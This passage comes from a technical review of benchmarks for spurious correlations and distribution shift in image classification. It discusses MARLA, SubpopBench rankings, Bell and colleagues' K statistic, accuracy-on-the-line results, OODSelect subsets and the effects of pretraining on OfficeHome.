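*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows the hidden-attribute setting more closely. Its method, MARLA, also starts from an ERM network, but it sets aside a fifth of the training data for the correction and leaves the validation set for tuning. It gives more weight to examples whose true label the network considers unlikely, then finds the few directions in feature space where the weighted examples vary most. Finally, it learns an adjustment to the network's outputs that can use only those directions, which leaves far less to fit than retraining the whole last layer.

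Without group labels, and with settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, MARLA has the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and is within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Gourabathina and colleagues compared it with 24 other methods but copied some of the scores from the original papers, so differences in networks and tuning may explain part of the lead.

They also test a case that SubpopBench leaves out, in which researchers know only some of the relevant groups. ERM already minimises the average loss, so a method that improves results on the known groups may do so by doing worse on a group nobody listed. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one group for which, if GroupDRO omits it, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal GroupDRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

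Five of the seven datasets used to test MARLA also belong to SubpopBench: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and CheXpert. The seven do not include MetaShift or SubpopBench's three attribute generalisation datasets, so MARLA's results do not show whether its correction helps when the test data contain attributes that were not in the training data.

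## Whether the benchmarks rank methods alike

Methods rank differently across SubpopBench's datasets. With attributes hidden, DFR ranks first on Waterbirds with 89.0%, and the next best method scores 77.5%. On MetaShift, DFR scores 81.4%, slightly below ERM's 82.1%, and ranks twelfth of 17 methods.

Bell and colleagues studied how common such conflicts are and whether some benchmarks are better guides than others. In December 2025, Samuel J. Bell's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed their 2024 paper only as a preprint.

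### Correlations between published scores

Bell and colleagues computed the correlation (Pearson's *r*) between each pair of datasets, using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for the setting with known attributes. A value of 1 would mean that the methods' scores on the two datasets rise and fall together exactly. Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, for example, is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the published results of WILDS.

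These correlations depend heavily on single methods and on whether the attributes are known. The table gives values of *r* calculated from SubpopBench's published scores:

| Datasets | Attributes known | Known, without one method | Attributes hidden | Hidden, without DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.70 (without MMD) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Waterbirds and MetaShift | 0.40 | 0.59 (without LfF) | −0.15 | −0.22 |
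| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | 0.18 (without DFR) | 0.39 | −0.12 |

With 19 methods, a correlation weaker than about 0.46 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, and all three values in the first column are weaker than that. MMD scores 24.4% on CelebA, far below every other method, and leaving it out raises the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA from mild to strong.

The example of DFR on NICO++ also reverses when the attributes are hidden, where DFR scores 38.0%, the best result, instead of 23.7%. Across the 17 methods with scores in both settings, the correlation between NICO++ scores with known and hidden attributes is −0.38, which is lower than the correlation between NICO++ and Waterbirds. The correlation between the two settings on Waterbirds is 0.65.

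Some change is to be expected, because when the attributes are known, DFR has to balance NICO++'s 360 combinations of class and context instead of its 60 classes. The validation set has only about 24 images per combination. DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ is 75.6%, against 84.5% for ERM, probably because its last layer had too little data to learn from.

DFR's weakness on NICO++ appears across different networks. Yang and colleagues also ran ERM and DFR from 11 starting points, which varied in architecture and pretraining. With attributes known, DFR beat ERM on Waterbirds all 11 times. On NICO++ it won once, tied twice and lost eight times. The two benchmarks therefore do rank these methods differently, even if the overall correlations are too uncertain to show much.

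### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three properties that a benchmark for spurious correlations should have, with a statistic for each:

- ERM failure means that ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others. The statistic is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power means that different methods get different scores. The statistic is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
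- Convergent validity means that benchmarks which test similar things rank methods similarly, while dissimilar ones need not. The statistic is how quickly the correlation between benchmarks falls as they become less similar.

They applied the tests to SubpopBench datasets and to two datasets of their own. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants contains pictures from Asia and Europe, and the continent is so hard to recognise that it should be useless as a shortcut. All the experiments used known attributes, and they selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

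ImageNetBG fails all three tests. ERM's accuracy varies by only 0.65 points across the dataset's groups, and the methods' scores vary by 2.16. This is weak evidence about backgrounds, because the groups are only classes. The 0.65 is also hard to reconcile with SubpopBench's own results, in which ERM's accuracy on its worst class is 7.4 points below its average accuracy. With nine classes, that gap implies a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points.

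MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the test of convergent validity. MetaShift passes all three tests, but its discriminative power is doubtful. The methods' scores on it have a standard deviation of 2.95 points, not much above the 2.16 for ImageNetBG, and Bell and colleagues give no cut-off. In SubpopBench's published scores with known attributes, the standard deviation for MetaShift is 2.9, but it falls to 1.5 without LfF, which scores about ten points below the other methods. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can distort the statistic.

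### K, a measure of how much the shortcut matters

Testing convergent validity requires a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues consider mutual information insufficient because it doesn't measure how easily the network can learn the attribute or the intended label. For example, it would stay the same if noise replaced every background in Waterbirds.

Their alternative compares two networks on the test group where accuracy is worst:

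*K* = log [ P(*Y* | *X*, *M*_RW) / P(*Y* | *X*, *M*_ERM) ].

*X* is the set of images in that group, and *Y* is their true labels. *M*_ERM is a network trained with ERM, and *M*_RW is the same kind of network trained with ReWeight, using known groups. *K* is high when reweighting makes the true labels much more probable. Bell and colleagues call *K* a Bayes factor, but it is simpler than one because it compares two trained networks without averaging over possible parameter values.

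The published values are too small to be sums over hundreds of images, so they are presumably averages per image. Waterbirds has a *K* of 1.32, which would result if reweighting raised the probability of the true label from 20% to 75% on every image. MetaShift's 0.18 corresponds to a rise from 75% to 90%. For NICO++, *K* is −0.47, so reweighting makes the predictions worse, for instance by lowering the probability from 40% to 25%.

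| Dataset | *K* | Normalised mutual information | Standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.11 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | Below 0.001 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | 12.7 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.80 | 0.39 (at the original colour rates) | 35.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 0.13 | 9.8 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | No attribute labels | 0.7 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.04 | 11.1 |

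*K* changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose when they strengthened the link between attribute and label, fell when they added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds, and rose when they added noise to the birds. Citybirds has the same *K* as Waterbirds, and Animals vs. Plants has a low *K* (0.22). Values computed with different learning rates and batch sizes correlated above 0.9 with the originals. Errors in the attribute labels made *K* less reliable, which is a concern for MetaShift.

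*K* is called "task difficulty due to spurious correlation", but it doesn't measure only that. CheXpert's recorded attributes carry almost no information about the label, yet its *K* is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds. This is probably because only about a tenth of its X-rays are clear, and weighting by group also corrects for a rare class. So two datasets can have the same *K* for unrelated reasons.

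Using *K* to predict whether rankings agree is also somewhat circular. *K* measures how much reweighting helps on a given dataset, and many of the methods compared are forms of reweighting, so datasets with a similar *K* should rank those methods similarly almost by construction. Bell and colleagues recomputed *K* using GroupDRO instead of simple reweighting and got nearly identical results (*r* = 0.97), but GroupDRO also reweights groups.

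The convergent validity scores call for similar caution. Waterbirds and Citybirds score highest, at 0.41 each, followed by CelebA at 0.34. Colored-MNIST scores 0.24 and MetaShift 0.15. The top two benchmarks each have a near-copy among the others, at a distance of zero in *K*, which probably makes agreement seem to depend more on *K* than it otherwise would.

### Choosing a method from the nearest benchmark

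Bell and colleagues propose using *K* to choose a method for a new dataset. The user computes the dataset's *K*, finds the valid benchmark with the nearest value, and uses the method that did best on that benchmark. This requires two trained networks and group labels, but the user doesn't have to try every method.

They tested the rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. One of them, Dollar Street, consists of photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. The table compares the rule with two simpler policies. Always using GroupDRO follows from averaging over all the benchmarks, and always using ReSample follows from averaging over the valid ones. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

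| New dataset | GroupDRO | ReSample | Nearest benchmark and its best method | Accuracy of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | Citybirds, ReWeight | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.5 |
| Colored-MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | Colored-MNIST, LISA | 72.3 |
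| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | MetaShift, ReSample | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | Citybirds, ReWeight | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | NICO++, Focal | 59.3 |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | | 71.8 |

Bell and colleagues report that the rule gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. On one of these, NICO++, it tied with the average over valid benchmarks because both led to ReSample. On the other four, it won by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The largest margin was on Waterbirds, where the recommendation came from a benchmark that is nearly a copy of Waterbirds. Someone with a real problem is unlikely to have a benchmark that similar to it.

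On MetaShift, the rule does worst of the three policies, 7.7 points below ReSample. The nearest valid benchmark is Colored-MNIST, which isn't very near (*K* of 0.80 against 0.18). Animals vs. Plants and ImageNetBG are much closer, but Bell and colleagues had ruled them out as invalid. NICO++ is almost exactly as far away as Colored-MNIST, in the other direction. This failure alone brings the rule's average below that of always using ReSample.

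But the failure was a matter of luck, because LISA, the best method on Colored-MNIST, beat ReSample there by only 0.1 points (71.09% to 70.99%). If the two had swapped places, the rule would have chosen ReSample for MetaShift, reached 80.0% there, and had the best average of the three policies, at 72.8%. Scores on Colored-MNIST vary widely across methods, with a standard deviation of 22 points, but the best methods score almost the same. Anyone using such a rule would do better to treat the leading methods as tied.

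The 7.7 points also correspond to only five photographs, because MetaShift's worst test group has about 65. In SubpopBench's published scores with known attributes, LISA scores 84.1% on MetaShift and ReSample scores 85.6%, a difference of one photograph.

The evidence for averaging over valid benchmarks alone isn't much stronger. Bell and colleagues compared the two averaging policies on nine datasets, the eight above and CivilComments, and ReSample beat GroupDRO on six. If the two methods were equally good, ReSample would still win on six or more about a quarter of the time. A safer conclusion from the same experiments is that CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and GroupDRO all have high typical accuracy and vary little between benchmarks, so any of them is a reasonable first choice when group labels are available.

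### Learning the choice from hundreds of datasets

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, study the same problem with many more examples. They drew 720 training sets from CelebA, varying their size, the rarity of classes and attributes, and the strength of the spurious correlation. They ran five methods on each set: ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling of small groups, undersampling of large groups, and logit adjustment, which requires a wider margin for rare groups. They then trained a small network, the selector, to predict from a description of the dataset which methods would come within five points of the best.

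The description includes the same kind of information that *K* adds to mutual information. Jiang and Teney compare how tightly images cluster by attribute and by label in a pretrained network's features. This comparison indicates whether the attribute or the label is easier to learn and, unlike *K*, requires no training on the new dataset.

They trained the selector on CelebA tasks only and then tried it on other datasets, including 129 tasks made from MetaShift's indoor and outdoor cats and dogs. These are the average worst-group errors with an 18-layer network, so lower is better:

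| Choice of method | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8 | 47.1 |
| Random choice | 53.4 | 43.1 |
| Always undersampling | 49.8 | 40.1 |
| Learned selector | 47.7 | 39.0 |
| Best method for each task | 44.9 | 36.4 |

The selector beats any single fixed method, so the best method depends on measurable properties of the data. But most of the improvement over ERM on MetaShift comes from always undersampling, and choosing a method for each task adds only 1.1 points.

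Jiang and Teney also tried a nearest-neighbour selector, which is the closest to Bell and colleagues' approach but compares the dataset descriptions instead of *K*. On CelebA it picked a suitable method for 38.6% of tasks, compared with 75.0% for the learned selector. The resulting errors differed much less, at 49.3% and 47.7% respectively. As in the nearest-benchmark experiment, picking the wrong method often raises the error only slightly.

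Jiang and Teney's tasks are simpler than the usual benchmarks. In the main image experiments, they retrained only the last layer of each network and did not tune each method separately. They also used Colored-MNIST and OfficeHome, but in the OfficeHome tasks the selector has to choose a method for distinguishing, for example, pens from knives when both Art and Clipart images appear in training. That is a subpopulation shift, so the results are limited evidence about the usual experiment, where the test style is absent from training.

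### Noise, invalidity or different questions

Noise is the simplest of several possible causes of a low correlation between two benchmarks. If two benchmarks would rank methods identically with unlimited test sets, but half of the variation in each set of scores is noise, the observed correlation would be only about 0.5. Bell and colleagues do not correct for noise, and it is a serious possibility for MetaShift and NICO++ because their worst groups are small.

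*BenchBrowser* (2026) first measures how much the ranking from a full test set differs from the ranking from a smaller sample of the same set. Only a larger difference counts as evidence that two sets of questions measure different things. One could run a similar check on MetaShift by splitting each test group in half and comparing how the two halves rank the methods. If the halves disagreed, there would be no reason to expect MetaShift's ranking to match that of Waterbirds.

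The small number of benchmarks is another limit. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, has 108 datasets and estimates how closely a ranking based on a given number of datasets would match one based on unlimited datasets. Bell and colleagues use 11 benchmark datasets in their tests of validity, and one is nearly a copy of another. The correlations between these benchmarks also aren't independent, because each benchmark appears in many pairs.

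The results also depend on the network. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) argues that starting from a pretrained model, as Bell and colleagues did, prevents accurate evaluation of methods for spurious correlations. The improved ERM network that To and colleagues trained already matches SubpopBench's best methods on CheXpert's worst group. With that network as the baseline, reweighting would have little left to correct, and CheXpert's *K* would probably fall close to zero.

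Group labels matter in the same way, because worst-group accuracy, *K* and many of the methods use them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested different ways of dividing the same training data on four datasets. Random subgroups generally made the methods worse, while moderate errors in sensible subgroups did less harm. A method's rank on a benchmark therefore depends partly on how the data is divided.

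Even if the two benchmarks still ranked methods differently after all these checks, that would not make either one invalid. Waterbirds tests whether a network can avoid relying on a strong background cue, whereas NICO++ mainly tests whether it can handle rare and missing combinations of object and context. A method can do well on one and poorly on the other, as DFR with known attributes seems to do, so an average of the two scores would be a misleading measure of robustness.

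Bell and colleagues largely accept this. Their convergent validity test requires agreement only between similar benchmarks, and they say that MultiNLI's failure is a reason to criticize its use as a test of spurious correlations, not the dataset itself. MultiNLI still separates methods that cope with a rare attribute from those that don't. Whether it is "invalid" depends on what one wants to measure, which the word "spurious" doesn't settle. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe how machine learning researchers have moved away from the word's statistical meaning, a non-causal relationship due to coincidence or confounding.

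*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a version of the test that avoids the circularity of *K*. It assigns each of 56 AI benchmarks to a concept, such as privacy or bias, and compares correlations within concepts to correlations between them. One could similarly sort image benchmarks in advance into those with a strong cue, those with rare classes and those with unseen attributes. But with only a handful of datasets of each kind, a few noisy scores could determine the result.

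## When better ordinary accuracy also means better accuracy under shift

Another way to find out what a benchmark tests is to train many different models and compare each one's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on the shifted data. On many benchmarks, models that do better on the first also do better on the second, and their scores fall close to a single line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Checking for it requires no group labels, unlike the validity tests that Bell and colleagues proposed.

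A model that relies more on a misleading cue should gain accuracy in-distribution and lose it after the shift. Some researchers have taken the linear trend, in which both accuracies rise together, as a sign that such cues are rare in practice, while others think it shows that the benchmarks are poor tests of them.

### How the plot is made

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy under shift for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each shift, they trained many models on the same source, tested them on held-out data from that source and on the shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other, with one point per model.

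They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a rise from 84.1% to 97.7% covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to 84.1%. The trends are much straighter on this scale. On an ordinary scale they tend to bend near the top, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A line on the rescaled axes has the form

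Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = *a* Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + *b*.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5. A model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy then scores 69.1% after the shift, and one with 97.7% scores 93.3%, so the model that was more accurate before the shift is still more accurate after it.

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Animal photographs from new camera sites gave a looser fit, at 88.1% for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% for those trained from scratch. When Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, the length of training and the amount of training data on several of the shifts, models moved along the line rather than off it.

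In-distribution accuracy did not always predict accuracy under shift. On Camelyon17, the tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relationship between the two accuracies.

### When a misleading cue breaks the line

In Colored-MNIST, a classifier that follows colour in a share *t* of the images where colour and shape conflict scores 75 + 10*t* per cent on the pooled training domains and 75 − 65*t* per cent in the reversed test domain. Each percentage point it gains in training by following colour therefore lowers its accuracy in the reversed domain by 6.5 points.

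A smaller change in the colour cue wouldn't have this effect. If colour contradicted the label in 20% of the test images, up from 15% in training, a colour-only rule would still beat a shape-only rule by 80% to 75%, and the models with the best in-distribution accuracy would still do best at test. The trend turns negative only when colour is wrong more often than shape, which is wrong 25% of the time. At 50%, colour has no link to the label, and a colour-only rule is right only half the time.

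Whether a benchmark can reveal reliance on a cue also depends on the combination of training and test sets. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results after adding a fourth domain to Colored-MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain remained very different from the median when colour mostly agreed with the label in the new domain, but came much closer to the median when colour mostly contradicted the label. In the latter case, the existing domain with the reversed correlation was a less severe test, presumably because the training data now contained another reversal.

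Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. They prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier under these conditions, and add that shortcuts can have the same effect by overshadowing more complex features. Colored-MNIST has both a shortcut and 25% label noise. But the absence of a positive correlation doesn't prove that a dataset contains a strong shortcut, because noise and nuisance features can be enough to remove it.

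### The argument that benchmarks are misspecified

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that when accuracy under shift rises with ordinary accuracy, this often reflects a fault in the benchmark. Researchers use these benchmarks to test robustness to spurious correlations, but their shifts don't make those correlations harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, describes a misspecified benchmark as one on which models can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the shifted data.

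The article gives the example of a network that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly by looking for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. This shortcut would still work on a test set from another hospital if most of the patients with collapsed lungs there had already been treated, but it would fail on a test set of untreated patients.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and they show that the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, which is that the spurious feature's correlation with the label must either reverse out of distribution or become weak enough relative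 to noise. The 25% threshold in Colored-MNIST is a simple case of this condition.

They then audited widely used datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show the line. They list the few they consider well specified and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more of them. A pandemic could change which patients a hospital treats and how its staff take X-rays, so a cue that used to go with a diagnosis might suddenly stop doing so.

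By this standard, Colored-MNIST's reversed domain is well specified by construction, and OfficeHome probably isn't. The closest direct evidence comes from PACS, which, like OfficeHome, has four picture styles. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,804 models on three of the PACS styles and tested them on the fourth, sketches (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.81.

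DomainBed's results for OfficeHome also suggest that networks with better accuracy on the training styles tend to do better on the hidden one. ERM scored almost the same whether Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose networks by accuracy on the training styles or on the hidden style. If the networks with the best in-distribution accuracy had been the worst on the hidden style, choosing by training-style accuracy would have given a much lower score, as it does on Colored-MNIST.

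A positive line can appear even when every model relies on a harmful cue, because the line depends on how the models differ from one another. Suppose every network follows the background in 20% of images and classifies the other 80% by the animal, with an accuracy *r* that varies between networks. If the background is right 90% of the time in-distribution and 10% of the time after the shift, the networks score 18 + 80*r* per cent before the shift and 2 + 80*r* per cent after it. Each network loses 16 points to the reversed cue, yet on ordinary axes the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The line shows only that the differences between the networks do not come mainly from a harmful cue.

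The strength of the correlation also depends on which models are tested. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear trend on Camelyon17, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two of its hospitals, using 944 models. Those 944 probably include more weak networks, which do badly everywhere and so strengthen the correlation. For the second hospital, the rank correlation is only 0.48.

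### Searching for examples on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the line on a whole test set might conceal groups of examples with the opposite trend. Their method, OODSelect, searches for them without attribute labels:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record whether each model classifies each shifted test example correctly.
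3. Choose a subset size *S* and give every test example a weight *sⱼ* between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(in-distribution accuracy, weighted test accuracy) + λ(*S* − Σ *sⱼ*)². Both accuracies are on the probit scale, and the second term keeps the total weight close to *S*.
4. Take the examples with weights near 1 as the subset, and recompute the correlation using models that played no part in the search.

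The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% are used to choose its settings, and the final correlation is calculated on the remaining 20%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated this for many values of *S* and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset they report for each dataset. VLCS contains photographs of five kinds of object from four collections, and the chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme ones can't dominate it.

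| Dataset | Models | Correlation, full test set | Largest subset with a reversal | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
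| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset, whose correlation the paper gives as −0.60, covers more than half of its test set. CivilComments comes close, and its true limit could be higher because the next size tested was 50,000.

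The two kinds of correlation disagree on PACS and on Camelyon17's hospital 5, so a few unusual models may account for those reversals. For hospital 5, both correlations are clearly negative in a smaller subset of 15,000 images. On PACS, the dataset most like OfficeHome, they agree only for subsets of 20 images or fewer, so PACS provides the least evidence of a hidden misleading cue.

MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says the work shows that the best models in one setting can be the worst in another. That is true of the selected subsets, but on the full test sets, the models that did better in one setting also did better in the other.

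### Could such subsets arise by chance?

A search through thousands of examples might find a reversal that exists only in the models used for the search. Computing the final correlation on other models guards against this. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with separate families of networks, for instance searching with one and testing on another. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions stayed the same.

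They compared their subsets with random ones, which nearly always kept a positive correlation (0.84 for 55,000 chest X-rays). Choosing the images least like the training data, as measured by the features of the pretrained network CLIP, often gave positive correlations too. Their subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, although each came from a separate search.

Another comparison used the examples that the most models got wrong. For small subsets, the correlation was usually exactly zero, probably because every model failed on every example, leaving no variation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't merely pick out difficult or mislabelled examples. The results for hospital 5 fit this conclusion less well. Its 2,500 most misclassified images have a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with +0.26 for OODSelect's subset of the same size.

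These controls are good evidence that better models do worse on some examples, but weaker evidence of how many such examples there are. Each example has a covariance with in-distribution accuracy, which is positive if better models are more likely to get it right and negative if they are less likely to. With ordinary accuracy, the trend on a subset has the same sign as the sum of its examples' covariances.

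An example that every model gets right has a covariance of zero, so the search can include it without changing the subset's total covariance. A subset of 10,000 examples could have a strongly negative correlation because of just 1,000 of them, with the other 9,000 being easy ones. The probit scale changes the exact correlation but should rarely change its direction. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore means that removing the right 23% of the X-rays is enough to reverse the overall trend, not that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

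Problems with the labels, rather than a spurious cue, could also cause the reversal. If an image has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This would happen with new models and new kinds of network too, so neither control would detect it. The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, and a model that learned the training collections' conventions especially well might disagree more often with the test collection's labels.

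One result suggests that label errors don't fully explain the reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which classify images from written descriptions, without training them on these datasets. The models' accuracy on the selected subsets still rose with their in-distribution accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.62. If wrong labels caused most of the reversal, better vision-language models should also have done worse on those subsets. The researchers don't treat this as proof that such models are robust, because the "in-distribution" images may be as new to the models as the others, or both sets may have been in their pretraining data.

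Running OODSelect on held-out in-distribution data would be a useful further check. If equally large reversals appeared there, the distribution shift could not be their cause.

### What the selected examples have in common

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also looked for what the images in each subset had in common. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones include centred bobcats in daylight. This would fit a network that depends on good lighting and a clear view, but a few example photographs can't establish that the network does. Automatic descriptions of the differences were less helpful. For VLCS, which contains everyday objects such as cars and chairs, one suggested difference was "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers call the descriptions inconsistent.

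The chest X-rays come with medical records, which allow a better test. The researchers report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity and on patients with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. They base this partly on a figure for the label "Pleural Other", which rises from 61% in the full test set to 68% in the selected subset. These percentages can't be shares of all the X-rays, because 39% of the selected X-rays show no finding, leaving at most 61% with any condition.

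Even a real increase would not show that better models do worse on these patients in general, because the search selected only some of them. Plotting the models' accuracy on every patient with the condition would test the claim directly.

### Are harmful cues rare in natural shifts?

The shifts that Miller and colleagues studied, such as new camera sites and later satellite images, were not designed to reward shortcuts. If shortcuts often did serious damage under such shifts, some of the more accurate models should have fallen well below the line. For a new problem that resembles these datasets, choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is sensible.

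The benchmarks aren't a representative sample of the places where people use classifiers. A cue can also survive the shift and still cause errors on the people or objects that are exceptions to it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give the example of the link between gender and occupation, which can bias recommendation systems. If the link is as strong in the test data as in the training data, a model that uses it will look accurate on average but still perform poorly for women in jobs held mostly by men. Some researchers would say that a correlation that holds in both datasets isn't spurious. The disagreement is partly about the word, but it affects the choice of metric. In SubpopBench's version of MetaShift, for instance, average accuracy can reward a network for using the indoor/outdoor cue, while worst-group accuracy penalises it.

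The evidence therefore supports only the claim that harmful cues seldom determine which model has the best average accuracy on the natural shifts researchers have collected. It doesn't show that the models are free of such cues or that every group benefits when average accuracy rises.

### What OfficeHome can still test

Stanford HAI's article reports advice to prefer benchmarks where ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift don't rise together. That is reasonable for testing whether a method removes reliance on a shortcut, but would be a mistake for testing whether a network recognises familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, which is a real problem even when no cue misleads. Lynch and colleagues describe DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored-MNIST, as tests of domain generalisation rather than spurious correlations. They also consider Colored-MNIST too simple to represent the complex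 backgrounds of real photographs, so a well-specified benchmark isn't necessarily realistic.

OfficeHome remains useful for comparing networks and training methods under changes in image style, and for measuring how much accuracy a method loses when there is no strong shortcut to remove. Invariant risk minimisation's low scores on OfficeHome are a reason not to use the method by default, but they are weak evidence of whether it would help when a cue's correlation with the label reverses between training and test.

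Researchers could use the same pictures for such a test by linking style to class. They could train a network on pens that are mostly clipart and knives that are mostly paintings, then swap the styles at test time. A network that had learned to tell clipart from paintings would do well on held-out pictures from the training distribution but badly after the swap, while one that had learned the objects' shapes would do about equally well on both.

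## What large-scale pretraining does to the scores

Pretraining can teach a network what a drawn pen looks like before it sees any OfficeHome pictures. Most of the photograph scores so far come from networks pretrained on another collection, usually ImageNet. Recent papers such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* still start with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The choice of pretraining can affect the score more than the choice of method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned the same way on OfficeHome scores between 34.2% and 65.5%, depending on its pretraining, while DomainBed's best specialised method beat ERM on OfficeHome by only 2.2 points.

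Pretraining could raise a score in three ways. The network may already have trained on images of the test condition, such as clip art. It may have learned features that distinguish the classes better in any condition. Or it may depend less on a misleading cue. The difference matters for a new problem, because training on clip art does not help a network classify a new kind of X-ray.

### ImageNet weights and the hidden style

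Freezing the pretrained weights is one way to find out how much an OfficeHome score depends on them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compares ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a whole ResNet-50, with training only the last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. In the table below, accuracies are in per cent, and FID measures the distance between two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

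| Hidden style | FID from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World | 57.0 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Art | 62.2 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Product | 78.3 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Clipart | 92.3 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| Average | | 67.9 | 65.5 |

Training only the last layer, with the pretrained features left unchanged, came within a point of CORAL's DomainBed score on OfficeHome (68.7%). Full fine-tuning scored higher than last-layer training only on Clipart, the style least like ImageNet. The paper concludes that the pretrained weights leak information about the test styles.

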